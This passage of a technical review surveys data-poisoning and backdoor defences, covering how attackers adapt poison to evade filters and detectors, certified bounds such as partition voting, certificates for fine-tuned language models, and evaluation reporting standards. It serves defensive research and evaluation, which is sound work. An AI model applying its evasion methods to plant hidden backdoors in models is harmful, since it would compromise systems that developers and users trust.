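Staying inside a filter's boundary usually makes each poisoned point less damaging, so a filter can be useful even if it never removes any poison. Koh and colleagues estimated this effect for each filter by checking how much stronger the attack became without it. With 1% poison, the influence attack reached 8% error on the dog and fish photographs without the filter that measures distance along the line between class centres, and 5% with it. On MNIST 1–7, the attack reached 4% error without that filter and had almost no effect with it. The filter based on distance to the class centre mattered most, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model as much as they like.

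An attacker can make up for weaker poisoned points by adding more of them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study models that predict a number, such as when a machine will need maintenance. Their attacker weighs the damage against the risk that the defender notices and discards the whole dataset. They argue that adding more poison can be easy in practice, because industrial sensors often come from a few manufacturers, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one device may be able to compromise many others with almost no extra effort. A defence that makes the attacker use twice as much poison helps only if the attacker can't easily add that much.

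Adding poison can also make an attack easier to notice. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured this trade-off for backdoors in image classifiers. Their defender doesn't filter the data, but uses the trusted images after training to look for a backdoor or to repair the model. They measure two properties of an attack:

- Detectability is the AUROC of a detector that tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones.
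- Robustness is the attack success rate left after a repair that may cost at most two points of accuracy.

The table shows how the BadNets attack changed with the number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success before repair | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

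With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked more than two thirds of the time and the detector could hardly detect it. But backdoors made with few images were easier to remove. Repairing a model with ten poisoned images in its training data lowered its accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for a model with 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum call using too many poisoned images over-poisoning and using too few under-poisoning.

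An evaluation can therefore make an attacker look stronger than any real one. If researchers test detection on a lightly poisoned model and repair on a heavily poisoned one, both defences may seem to fail even though no single attack defeated both. Researchers should test both defences on the same poisoned model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks against their own defences. The first splits the trigger into eight pieces and puts only one piece in each poisoned image. At least 35% of attempts still succeeded after repair, even when the trusted images amounted to 5% of the training set, but the detector found these backdoors easily. The second kept a success rate of at least 75%, with detectability no higher than 0.66. However, it needs control of the training process, so it isn't a data poisoning attack. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to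 remove.

The evidence for the trade-off is good but narrow. The experiments mainly varied the number of poisoned images, and each repair result in the main comparison comes from one run. On CIFAR-10, detection was mediocre for several attacks, with scores between 0.65 and 0.76, so the defender depended mostly on repair. The experiments also didn't cover data filters, where a similar trade-off probably applies, since adding poison leaves more of it in the data at any given recall but also gives the filter a larger group to find.

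### Adapted attacks that no longer work

Changing an attack to evade a filter can weaken it so much that it stops working. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard around this possibility. They argue that a small amount of poison has to push the model repeatedly towards the same behaviour, and that this repetition leaves traces in the data that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack.

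To test the argument, they let an attacker who knew everything about the filter adapt three attacks. The attacker could make small changes to the images, vary the wording of the poisoned text, or do both. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs. The number after "wording" is how many alternative phrasings the attacker used.

| Attack | Adaptation | Poison removed | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
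|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | none | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | wording (4) | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | images and wording (4) | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | none | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | none | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | wording (2) | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | wording (8) | 29.3% | 11.5% | 28.8% |

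In the third row, the filter did almost nothing, and the adapted attack barely worked even without it. Attack success with the filter stayed near 10%, which could easily be mistaken for a fairly good defence, but the filter's recall had fallen from 100% to 1%. With no filter, the adapted attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time. That is 2.5 points above the 5.6% that Li and colleagues measured after removing every poisoned pair from the original BadCLIP++ dataset, and the gap is smaller than the variation between runs of the adapted attack.

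The Text-Guided Backdoor is the counterexample. With two phrasings, the attacker hid most of the poison without weakening the attack. The filter's recall fell to 12.7%, and success with the filter rose from 1.6% to 16.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs. Success without the filter went from 26.5% to 33.9%, but the standard deviation for the second figure was 18.9 points, so that rise could be chance. The rise with the filter is harder to explain that way. With eight phrasings, average success was higher with the filter than without it, but the standard deviation was over 20 points.

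Li and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that evasion always weakens an attack. They also built the attacks themselves, using a fairly short search for changes to the images (40 steps from each of two starting points). A longer search might find changes that hide the poison and weaken the attack less.

An evaluator who reports an adaptive attack therefore also has to report how well the adapted version works with no defence:

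cost of evasion = A_p of the original attack − A_p of the adapted attack

For BadCLIP++ with changes to both images and wording, adapting the attack to evade the filter reduces its effect by 87.4 − 8.1 = 79.3 points. For the Text-Guided Backdoor with two phrasings, the loss is 26.5 − 33.9 = −7.4 points, so on these averages evasion did not weaken the attack. If the loss is large and the adapted attack has little more effect than a clean-trained control shows, the filter has protected the model by forcing the attacker to give up most of the effect, even if it removed no poison. Each adapted version must separately meet the earlier condition that an attack works without the defence, since an adaptation can fail even when the original succeeds.

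### What to assume the attacker knows

Full knowledge covers several separate things, and an attacker may have some of them but not others.

| What the attacker may know | How they could learn it | What they can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The filtering method | published papers and software | make the poison look ordinary in general |
| The exact threshold | published defaults or a leak | plan for a stricter filter |
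| The clean training data | public sources | use similar data |
| The model and its training settings | published details or a leak | use a similar model |

Keeping the defence secret may not help much. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and who designs poison against an unprotected model while trying to keep it inconspicuous. These attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

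The attacker may not need to know the exact threshold τ either. They can plan for a stricter filter than the defender probably uses, and poison that passes the stricter filter also passes the looser one. By doing so, the attacker gives up roughly the difference between V at the two thresholds. A defender who chooses the strength at random, as in Ou and Samavi's game, forces the attacker to give up some of this difference or risk having the poison filtered out.

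An attacker's knowledge of the model matters more against some filters than others. Koh and colleagues kept the poisoned data fixed and changed how the defender trained, using either a single pass through the data or a different training loss. After either change, the attacks remained effective against every filter except the one based on training loss, which then prevented much of the damage. That filter scores points using the trained model, so an attacker who is wrong about the model will misjudge which points pass.

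How much the attacker needs to know also depends on the goal. To raise the error on all inputs by poisoning 3% of the training data, an attacker must place the poisoned points carefully, so the attacks of Koh and colleagues use knowledge of the clean data and the model. They point out that some backdoor attackers need neither. Secrecy is therefore more plausible as a protection against indiscriminate attacks than against backdoors.

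Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge, arguing that a defence should withstand such an attacker even if most attackers know less. A defender usually can't check what an attacker has learned. A defence that works only while its threshold stays secret can fail after one leak, and the filter's output would not show that it had failed.

The main objection is that such attackers may be very rare. Choudhary and colleagues built an adaptive attack on their attention filter that keeps the variance of attention low while still producing the attacker's answer. It raised attack success on the multiple-choice news questions to 20%, still lower than with no defence. But the attacker needed full access to the model and everything it would read, and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing per question. The researchers call this impractical at scale.

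At that speed, attacking a thousand questions could take up to 116 days on the same hardware, so the objection is reasonable if the attacker wants to corrupt a whole question-answering service, but weak if the attacker cares about only one question, such as whether a particular product is safe. Computing time can also fall quickly. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds without using a graphics processor.

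Evaluators can run both kinds of test, because the results support different claims. If an attacker with full knowledge tries hard and fails, that is good evidence for the defence, since one who knows less would probably fail too. If that attacker succeeds, the defence doesn't fully mitigate the attack in the worst case, but an ordinary attacker might still fail. Success by an attacker with little knowledge is a much more serious failure, because many people could do the same. The 20% that Choudhary and colleagues report would fail a 10% cut-off, so by that standard their filter doesn't fully mitigate attacks by someone with full access. Testing whether it does so against an attacker who can only plant a passage and has to guess the rest would take a separate attack, designed for the filter without access to the model.

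## Guarantees that cover every attack within a budget

Testing a filter gives only a lower limit on V, the highest test error that any attacker could cause. Trying more attacks helps, but the number of possible poisoned datasets is practically unlimited, so no series of failed attacks rules out a successful one.

A certified bound gives an upper limit on V if the proof's assumptions hold. The best known attack gives a lower limit, so V lies between the two. If the certified bound is 7% error and the best known attack reaches 4%, a better attack can raise the error by at most three percentage points.

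### Bounding the damage behind a filter

Before Koh, Steinhardt and Liang broke the five filters, they had worked out how much damage an attacker could do despite two of them. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) combines the filter based on distance to the class centre with the one based on distance along the line between class centres. The attacker can plant any point, but the model trains only on points in F, the set that both filters accept.

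Let the clean data contain n examples, and let the attacker add ε × n more. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

The loss is the training penalty for one example and is never negative. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the surviving poison together, so the defender's total is at most the total for θ. Divided by n, the total for θ is at most U(θ), because no surviving poisoned point can have a higher loss under θ than the worst point in F. U(θ) is therefore an upper bound on the defender's loss whatever the attacker plants, and this holds for any θ the evaluator chooses.

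Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of no more than 0.2 on any point in F. With 30% poison, the limit on the average loss is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every example it misclassifies, so an average loss of 0.09 means it misclassifies at most 9% of examples.

The evaluator then looks for the θ with the smallest U. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues finds the point in F where the current model has the highest loss, adjusts the model to reduce that loss, and repeats. The points it collects form an attack, which gives a lower limit to compare with the upper one. They proved that if the poison can't change the region, the gap between the two limits on training loss closes as the dataset grows.

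Going from training loss to test error requires assuming that the test data resemble the clean training data and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. The second assumption is needed because U is calculated as if the defender kept all the clean data. The formula therefore leaves out the harm from losing clean data, which makes the bound a poor guide to defence strength. Tightening the filter shrinks F, which can lower U but never raise it.

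### When poison moves the region

At first, Steinhardt and colleagues gave the filters the true class averages, so the poison couldn't affect F. Real defenders rarely know these averages, although poison also can't change some real filters, such as one that accepts only documents made up of approved words. In a second set of experiments, the filters used averages computed from the poisoned data.

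| Dataset | Class averages from | Poison added | Error without poison | Proven limit | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | clean data | 30% | 1% | 7% | 4% or less |
| Dogs and fish | clean data | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% or less |
| IMDB reviews | clean data | 3% | 12% | far above the attack | 23% |
| MNIST 1–7 | poisoned data | 30% | 1% | – | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | poisoned data | 30% | 1% | – | 22% |

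With the true averages, the two image datasets were provably hard to attack, but the film reviews were not. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which makes F large without moving the classes further apart.

When the averages were computed from the poisoned data, the attacker placed almost all the poison at a single spot. This pulled one class average towards it and rotated the line between the two averages, so the poison could sit far on the wrong side of the other class and still pass. This is the 2017 attack that added 39 points to the error on MNIST 1–7. It needs a lot of poison, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that MNIST 1–7 was safe at 5% or less.

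The calculation needs clean data, so a defender who has only the mixed dataset can't run it. The paper recommends using it to compare filters at the design stage, on datasets similar to the one the defender will use. The calculation also requires a convex loss, one with no false low points where training can get stuck, which rules out neural networks.

### A vote among separately trained models

A defender can also get a guarantee without looking for poison at all, by limiting how many models each example can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

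1. Compute a number from each training example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input. The label with the most votes wins, and a fixed order of labels settles ties.

Adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. This holds only if an example's part depends on the example alone. If it depended on the example's position in the list, one insertion could move every later example to a different part. Training on the same data must also always give the same model, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and sort the examples.

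Suppose there are 250 parts, and 140 models classify an image as a cat, 90 as a dog and 20 as something else. In the worst case, each change to the data turns a vote for cat into a vote for dog, which narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 25 changes, the vote is tied at 115 each. In general,

changes tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the answer survives 25 changes if cat wins ties and 24 if dog does. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so 25 changes cover only 12 edits. In a dataset of 50,000, they cover a poison rate of 0.05%.

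If the defender's dataset differs from the clean one by at most 25 additions and removals, the vote on the clean data would give the same answer. Unlike the bound based on F, this guarantee needs no clean data or assumptions about what the data look like.

### The number of parts as a strength setting

The number of tolerated changes can never exceed k/2, so a stronger guarantee needs more parts, which leaves each model with fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets, including one of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many changes at least half of the test images could withstand and still be labelled correctly.

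| Dataset | k | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
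| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On handwritten digits, raising k improves the guarantee and reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the guarantee and accuracy, because the models become too weak for their votes to produce a wide margin. Even with 50 parts, the vote is about 25 points less accurate than the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the SAGE experiment, far more than a tolerance of two points, though the two used different networks. The guarantee covers nine images, while gradient matching typically uses 500.

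Larger budgets quickly become impossible for a difficult task. Tolerating a poison rate of ε in a dataset of N examples means tolerating ε × N changes, which takes at least 2 × ε × N parts. Each part then has at most

N / (2 × ε × N) = 1 / (2 × ε)

examples, however large the dataset is. At 1% poison that is 50 examples, and at 0.1% it is 500. Models trained on so little data would also have to agree unanimously to reach the limit.

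A defender who can rule out some attacks gets a much stronger guarantee. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be split among the models. Using this method with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee for at least half of the test images held against up to 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds new images.

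### What an unchanged answer leaves open

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. If all 250 models mistake a dog for a cat, that mistake gets the strongest certificate available. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified for a given budget. Of the four training conditions, the certificate compares the defended model trained on poisoned data with the defended model trained on clean data. Measuring the accuracy lost by splitting the data requires a comparison with the undefended control.

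Certificates can also be very pessimistic, so a low certified accuracy is not evidence that a damaging attack exists. Suya and colleagues point out that an improved version of the vote with 1,200 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% on MNIST at 1% poison. Yet the strongest known indiscriminate attack, with three times as much poison, only reduces an ordinary neural network from over 99% accuracy to about 90%. With the basic vote, a budget of 600 changes is exactly k/2, so only a unanimous vote could be certified. The calculation also assumes that a single poisoned example completely controls its model, and that the attacker can use the whole budget separately on each test input, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to spread one budget over all of them.

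Researchers have narrowed this gap in different ways. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes the improved vote, which uses each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for certificates for standard training that are sound, meaning they never cover a prediction that an attacker could change, and complete, meaning they cover every other prediction.

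In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test input, so a certificate for a clean photograph doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger on it. The models can vote on the triggered photograph too, but the resulting certificate only shows that models trained on clean data would give the same answer. This protects the defender if the trigger alone wouldn't fool those models.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers both changes with one guarantee. Its budget limits how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each image may move, whether labels may change, and how far the test image may move. The defender trains many models on random samples of the data with random noise added, adds noise to the test image, and takes a vote of the models. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and required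 training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

In telling 1s from 7s, the method kept more than 45% certified accuracy when the attacker altered 2% of the training images. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set certified almost nothing beyond 0.5%. Each altered image could move by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is one black pixel turned white, or the same total change spread over many pixels. A small white square, like the trigger in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, would exceed this limit. Rose and Oprea found that on MNIST, with a distance limit of 2, the guarantee against altered training images was nearly the same as with no limit.

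*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives another method for the joint problem, combining separate guarantees for training and for test inputs into one. Its experiments also use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Since k/2 limits the vote, a different kind of defence might do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that none can, apart from a constant factor. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the most efficient learning method can usually classify a given input correctly. Then, in a dataset of N examples, an attacker who adds and removes about N/n of them can reduce any learning method to guessing on that input:

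lethal dose ≈ constant × N / n

If a task needs 1,000 examples and the dataset has 50,000, the lethal dose is on the order of 50 poisoned examples. Intuitively, with that many, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one poisoned example on average, so the defender can no longer rely on getting a clean sample large enough to learn from.

Wang and colleagues proved this for three simplified problems. In one, the inputs fall into perfectly separate groups and the learner only has to find each group's label. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each label. In the third, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. The general statement is still a conjecture.

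If it is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence, provided the models learn efficiently from small samples. The practical advice is then to improve the learning method. Wang and colleagues did this by training on randomly altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, their models needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so they could use about twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the number of tolerated changes. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses the ratio N/n to estimate how many parts a dataset can support before accuracy suffers. Its experiments on ImageNet, with 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, used only 3 to 16 parts, and with 16 parts no certificate can exceed eight changes.

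Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best possible defence can tolerate grows with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tried, but they trained their models without any defence, so their finding is compatible with the conjecture.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

A system that keeps learning from user feedback gives the attacker a chance to see how the model responds and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse a model that updates after every example. Each example is poisoned with probability ε, and the attacker, who knows the whole history, may pick any point in a permitted set. They proved that, for any function h that assigns a number to each model θ,

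long-run average damage ≤ the largest value of [damage(θ) + expected h(θ′) − h(θ)]

where θ′ is the model after the next update, and the largest value is over all models and all permitted poisoned points. The changes in h cancel out over a long run, so adding them doesn't alter the average. A well-chosen h makes the bracket similar for every model, which brings its largest value close to the true average.

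They computed the bound for linear classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% poison. None of the three attacks they tried did more damage than the bound. They also used the bound to choose the learning rate and the weight penalty, by minimising a mixture of the ordinary loss and the certified damage. They chose these settings on other pairs of classes, such as 4s and 9s, before testing on 1s and 7s. This avoids tuning a defence on the attack later used to test it.

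The method doesn't yet extend to neural networks. It limits a long-run average, so the model could still be much worse than the bound for a while. A vote among separately trained models also covers an attacker who reacts, if the defender stores the data and retrains from it, because the guarantee holds for every dataset within the budget. The budget then has to include everything the attacker has added since collection began.

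### The largest certified models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) appears to cover the largest language models with published certificates against poisoned training data. Ghitu and Wicker split the fine-tuning data, train a copy of the model on each part, and have the copies vote on each next token. Text generation, unlike image labelling, allows many acceptable answers, so they certify two properties. Stability means that the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

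Their largest budget was for a model with about one billion parameters that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to cause a different valid call, and the largest possible guarantee was 250. A call can be wrong even with a strong certificate, and the model chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Producing an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies of the model in parallel would remove most of the delay.

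Experiments on models with two and four billion parameters used 20 parts and budgets of up to nine changes. With the four-billion-parameter model and an improved voting rule, the method certified the first token as unchanged on 54% of prompts at nine changes, and certified an average of only 1.3 tokens in a row. For comparison, the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

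The vote also helped against attacks far outside the certified budget. When an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to teach the models people's preferences, the vote reduced attack success in every case, including from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst one. This result is experimental and applies only to the attack tested.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining text could influence all 500 votes.

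## What an evaluation should report

Proofs so far cover only small poisoning budgets, so a defender usually has to rely on published experiments. How much those experiments can show depends on what the papers report. The review by Abad and colleagues is the fullest account of current practice.

### How papers report now

The 183 papers they reviewed date from 2018 to 2025, and nearly all come from nine leading conferences in machine learning and computer security.

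| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Releases its code | about 80% |
| Reports attack success | about 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Reports clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Tests an attacker who adapts to the defence | about 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Uses ImageNet | about 20% |
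| Reports running time | about 5% |
| Measures how well the attack hides | 9 of 183 papers |

Some of the gaps are reasonable, since a paper about detecting backdoored models may report detection accuracy instead of attack success. The figures also represent backdoor defences in general better than data filters, because only a few per cent of the papers study defences applied before training. The share that study filters may be higher, because Abad and colleagues class at least one filter, spectral signatures, as a defence applied during training.

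The tests cover a narrow range of datasets and attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021.

### From digits to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 15 defences with public code on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They used four types of neural network, five attacks, and poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also included runs on clean data.

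Two defences did well on MNIST. NAD trains the finished model further on clean data, and PDB plants its own defensive backdoor during training. Both reduced average attack success to roughly 10–18% and kept accuracy between 92% and 99%. On ImageNet, NAD left a model with 0.1% accuracy, and PDB did not finish within ten hours. The table shows each defence's average at 1% poison, over only the attacks and networks for which it gave results.

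| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | not finished | not finished |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| BaDExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

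Meta-Sift, the only defence that worked on ImageNet, ruined the models on CIFAR-100. A defence that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another, even an easier one.

On ImageNet, ABL kept 69.7% accuracy with no poison, but accuracy fell to 0.1% with 1% poison. An evaluator who tested it only on clean models would have called it harmless. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ABL ruined most of the never-poisoned models that Xu and colleagues tried it on.

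To measure chance variation, Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, with a 0.5% poison rate and one type of network. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. For those defences, a single run at this poison rate is therefore weak evidence of how well they stop the attack.

They used every defence at its default settings, which they call the only fair and realistic choice, but they admit that this probably understated how well several defences work. The ImageNet failures therefore show that the defaults don't transfer, which matters to anyone who would install a defence as published. NAD and I-BAU might still work with settings chosen for ImageNet.

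The review makes eleven recommendations and adds some guidelines. These bear most directly on a claim of mitigation:

- Run the defence on a model with no backdoor, and report its accuracy.
- Tune and validate on several datasets, from simple to hard, and use different families of network.
- Include easy attacks as well as hard ones. One defence in their tests left BadNets at 93.8% on CIFAR-100.
- Always include an attacker who knows the defence.
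- Choose attacks that hide in different ways, instead of many that resemble one another.
- Repeat each experiment and report the spread as well as the average.
- Tune the competing defences as carefully as the new one, or leave them all at their defaults.
- Report running time next to that of the undefended system, and publish the code.

Abad and colleagues don't ask for results at several defence strengths, for the number of poisoned examples left, or for a margin within which a defended model counts as equal to a clean one.

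### Official guidance

The most relevant official advice is a short passage in NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers make different assumptions and use different methods. They advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, since it must also withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet. They concede that such testing is difficult and slow, and say this is why many new defences look strong at first and then fail.

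They also want researchers to measure robustness and accuracy together and compare defences by plotting one against the other. A defence that improves one but worsens the other is not clearly better. They note that data sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than when the poison is stealthy, so testing only at a high poison rate may overstate how well a filter works.

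The guidance is voluntary. It also doesn't recommend a level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the application. Evaluators therefore have to choose their own tolerances.

Other official documents cover testing more generally and are not specific to poisoning. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft practices for benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can hide assumptions, mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES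 Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). An earlier version from April 2025 lists "appropriate testing and evaluation" among ETSI's principles. According to AI News, developers who collect training data from public sources must record where and when they got it, and repeat security testing after a major update such as retraining on new data. Repeating the tests makes sense for a filter because new data can have a different poison rate, and the recall measured on the old data may no longer apply. However, ETSI did not design the standard for academics who build and test systems only for research, and these academics write many of the papers that propose defences.

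### Benchmarks with fixed settings

A benchmark makes results comparable by fixing the data, models, attacks and scores. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built an early one in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* after finding that the success of poisoning attacks depended heavily on the test set-up. Similar projects now exist for federated learning. *BackFed* (2025) fixes the datasets, threat models and metrics, and its tests exposed failures in leading defences, especially with realistic participation and adaptive triggers. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which covers systems whose participants hold different features of the same records, also found that attacks and defences were highly sensitive to the set-up.

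*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these projects for image classifiers. It tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four types of network, at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, and published 11,492 results along with the code and models.

An evaluation should report results at several poison rates, because attack success does not always rise with the rate. It mostly did with activation clustering and spectral signatures, as expected of filters that miss a fixed share of the poison. With defences that fine-tune the model, it rose and then fell sharply. More poison can also help ABL, which sets aside 500 suspicious examples early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 was poisoned when the poison rate was 5%, but all of them were at 10%. Testing ABL only at 10% would have missed the failure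 at 5%.

Wu and colleagues also varied the settings of individual defences on CIFAR-10. The settings had little effect on ABL and I-BAU but a very strong effect on three defences that prune the network. Results at default settings are therefore a much poorer guide to those three defences than to ABL and I-BAU.

Their benchmark combines attack success and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

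DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

An evaluation should report attack success and accuracy separately, even if a benchmark combines them into one score for ranking. Suppose the score is the fall in attack success minus the fall in accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2, so that a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose also that a backdoor works every time on a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, and a defence makes the model give every image the same label, one other than the attacker's target. Attack success falls by 100 points and accuracy falls by 84, to 10%, so the defence scores (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.58. A defence that cut attack success to 90% without reducing accuracy would score only 0.55.

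Fixed settings can also spread a mistake. BackdoorBench's models are under-trained for three of its 16 attacks, including WaNet, and this makes some defences appear to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark. None mentioned the problem, and two claimed no loss of accuracy in results that depended on the under-trained models. One of these reported that its defence, CGD, raised accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. Xu and colleagues found that CGD also raised accuracy by 2.43 points on a model trained the same way without poisoning, but lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected learning-rate schedule.

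The error hardly changed the ranking of defences within any one attack, because they all started from the same model. The benchmark was therefore still useful for ranking defences, but misleading about how much a defence harms the model. A clean control would have exposed the problem in any of the 48 papers.

### A minimum report

The table lists what an evaluation should report to support a claim of mitigation. Items marked "inferred" in the last column go beyond the published guidance and follow from experiments described in the earlier sections.

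| What to state | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success and clean accuracy in all four conditions: clean and poisoned data, with and without the defence | separates leftover poison from ordinary mistakes | Abad and colleagues for clean models; Xu and colleagues for matched controls |
| Tolerances for attack success (δ) and lost accuracy (κ), fixed in advance | nobody can move the cut-off after seeing the result | inferred |
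| The exact setting, how the researchers chose it and with what data | knowledge of the trigger can flatter a defence | Abad and colleagues for equal tuning; otherwise inferred |
| Attack success and accuracy over a range of strengths | a filter can fail at 1% removal and do well at 5% | Vassilev and colleagues for plotting the two together; the range is inferred |
| Recall, false positive rate and number of poisoned examples left | high recall can still leave enough poison | inferred |
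| The scoring rule, with refusals and accuracy on attacked inputs | an attack can fail because the system stopped working | the building-regulations thesis for refusals; Wu and colleagues for accuracy |
| Several poison rates, including low ones | more poison can make an attack easier to stop | inferred |
| Numbers of targets, tests and training runs, with the spread and an interval | a few trials can miss an attack that sometimes works | Abad and colleagues for repeated runs; the equivalence interval is inferred |
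| What the attacker knows, with at least one adapted attack | ordinary attacks may be easy to spot | Abad and colleagues; Vassilev and colleagues |
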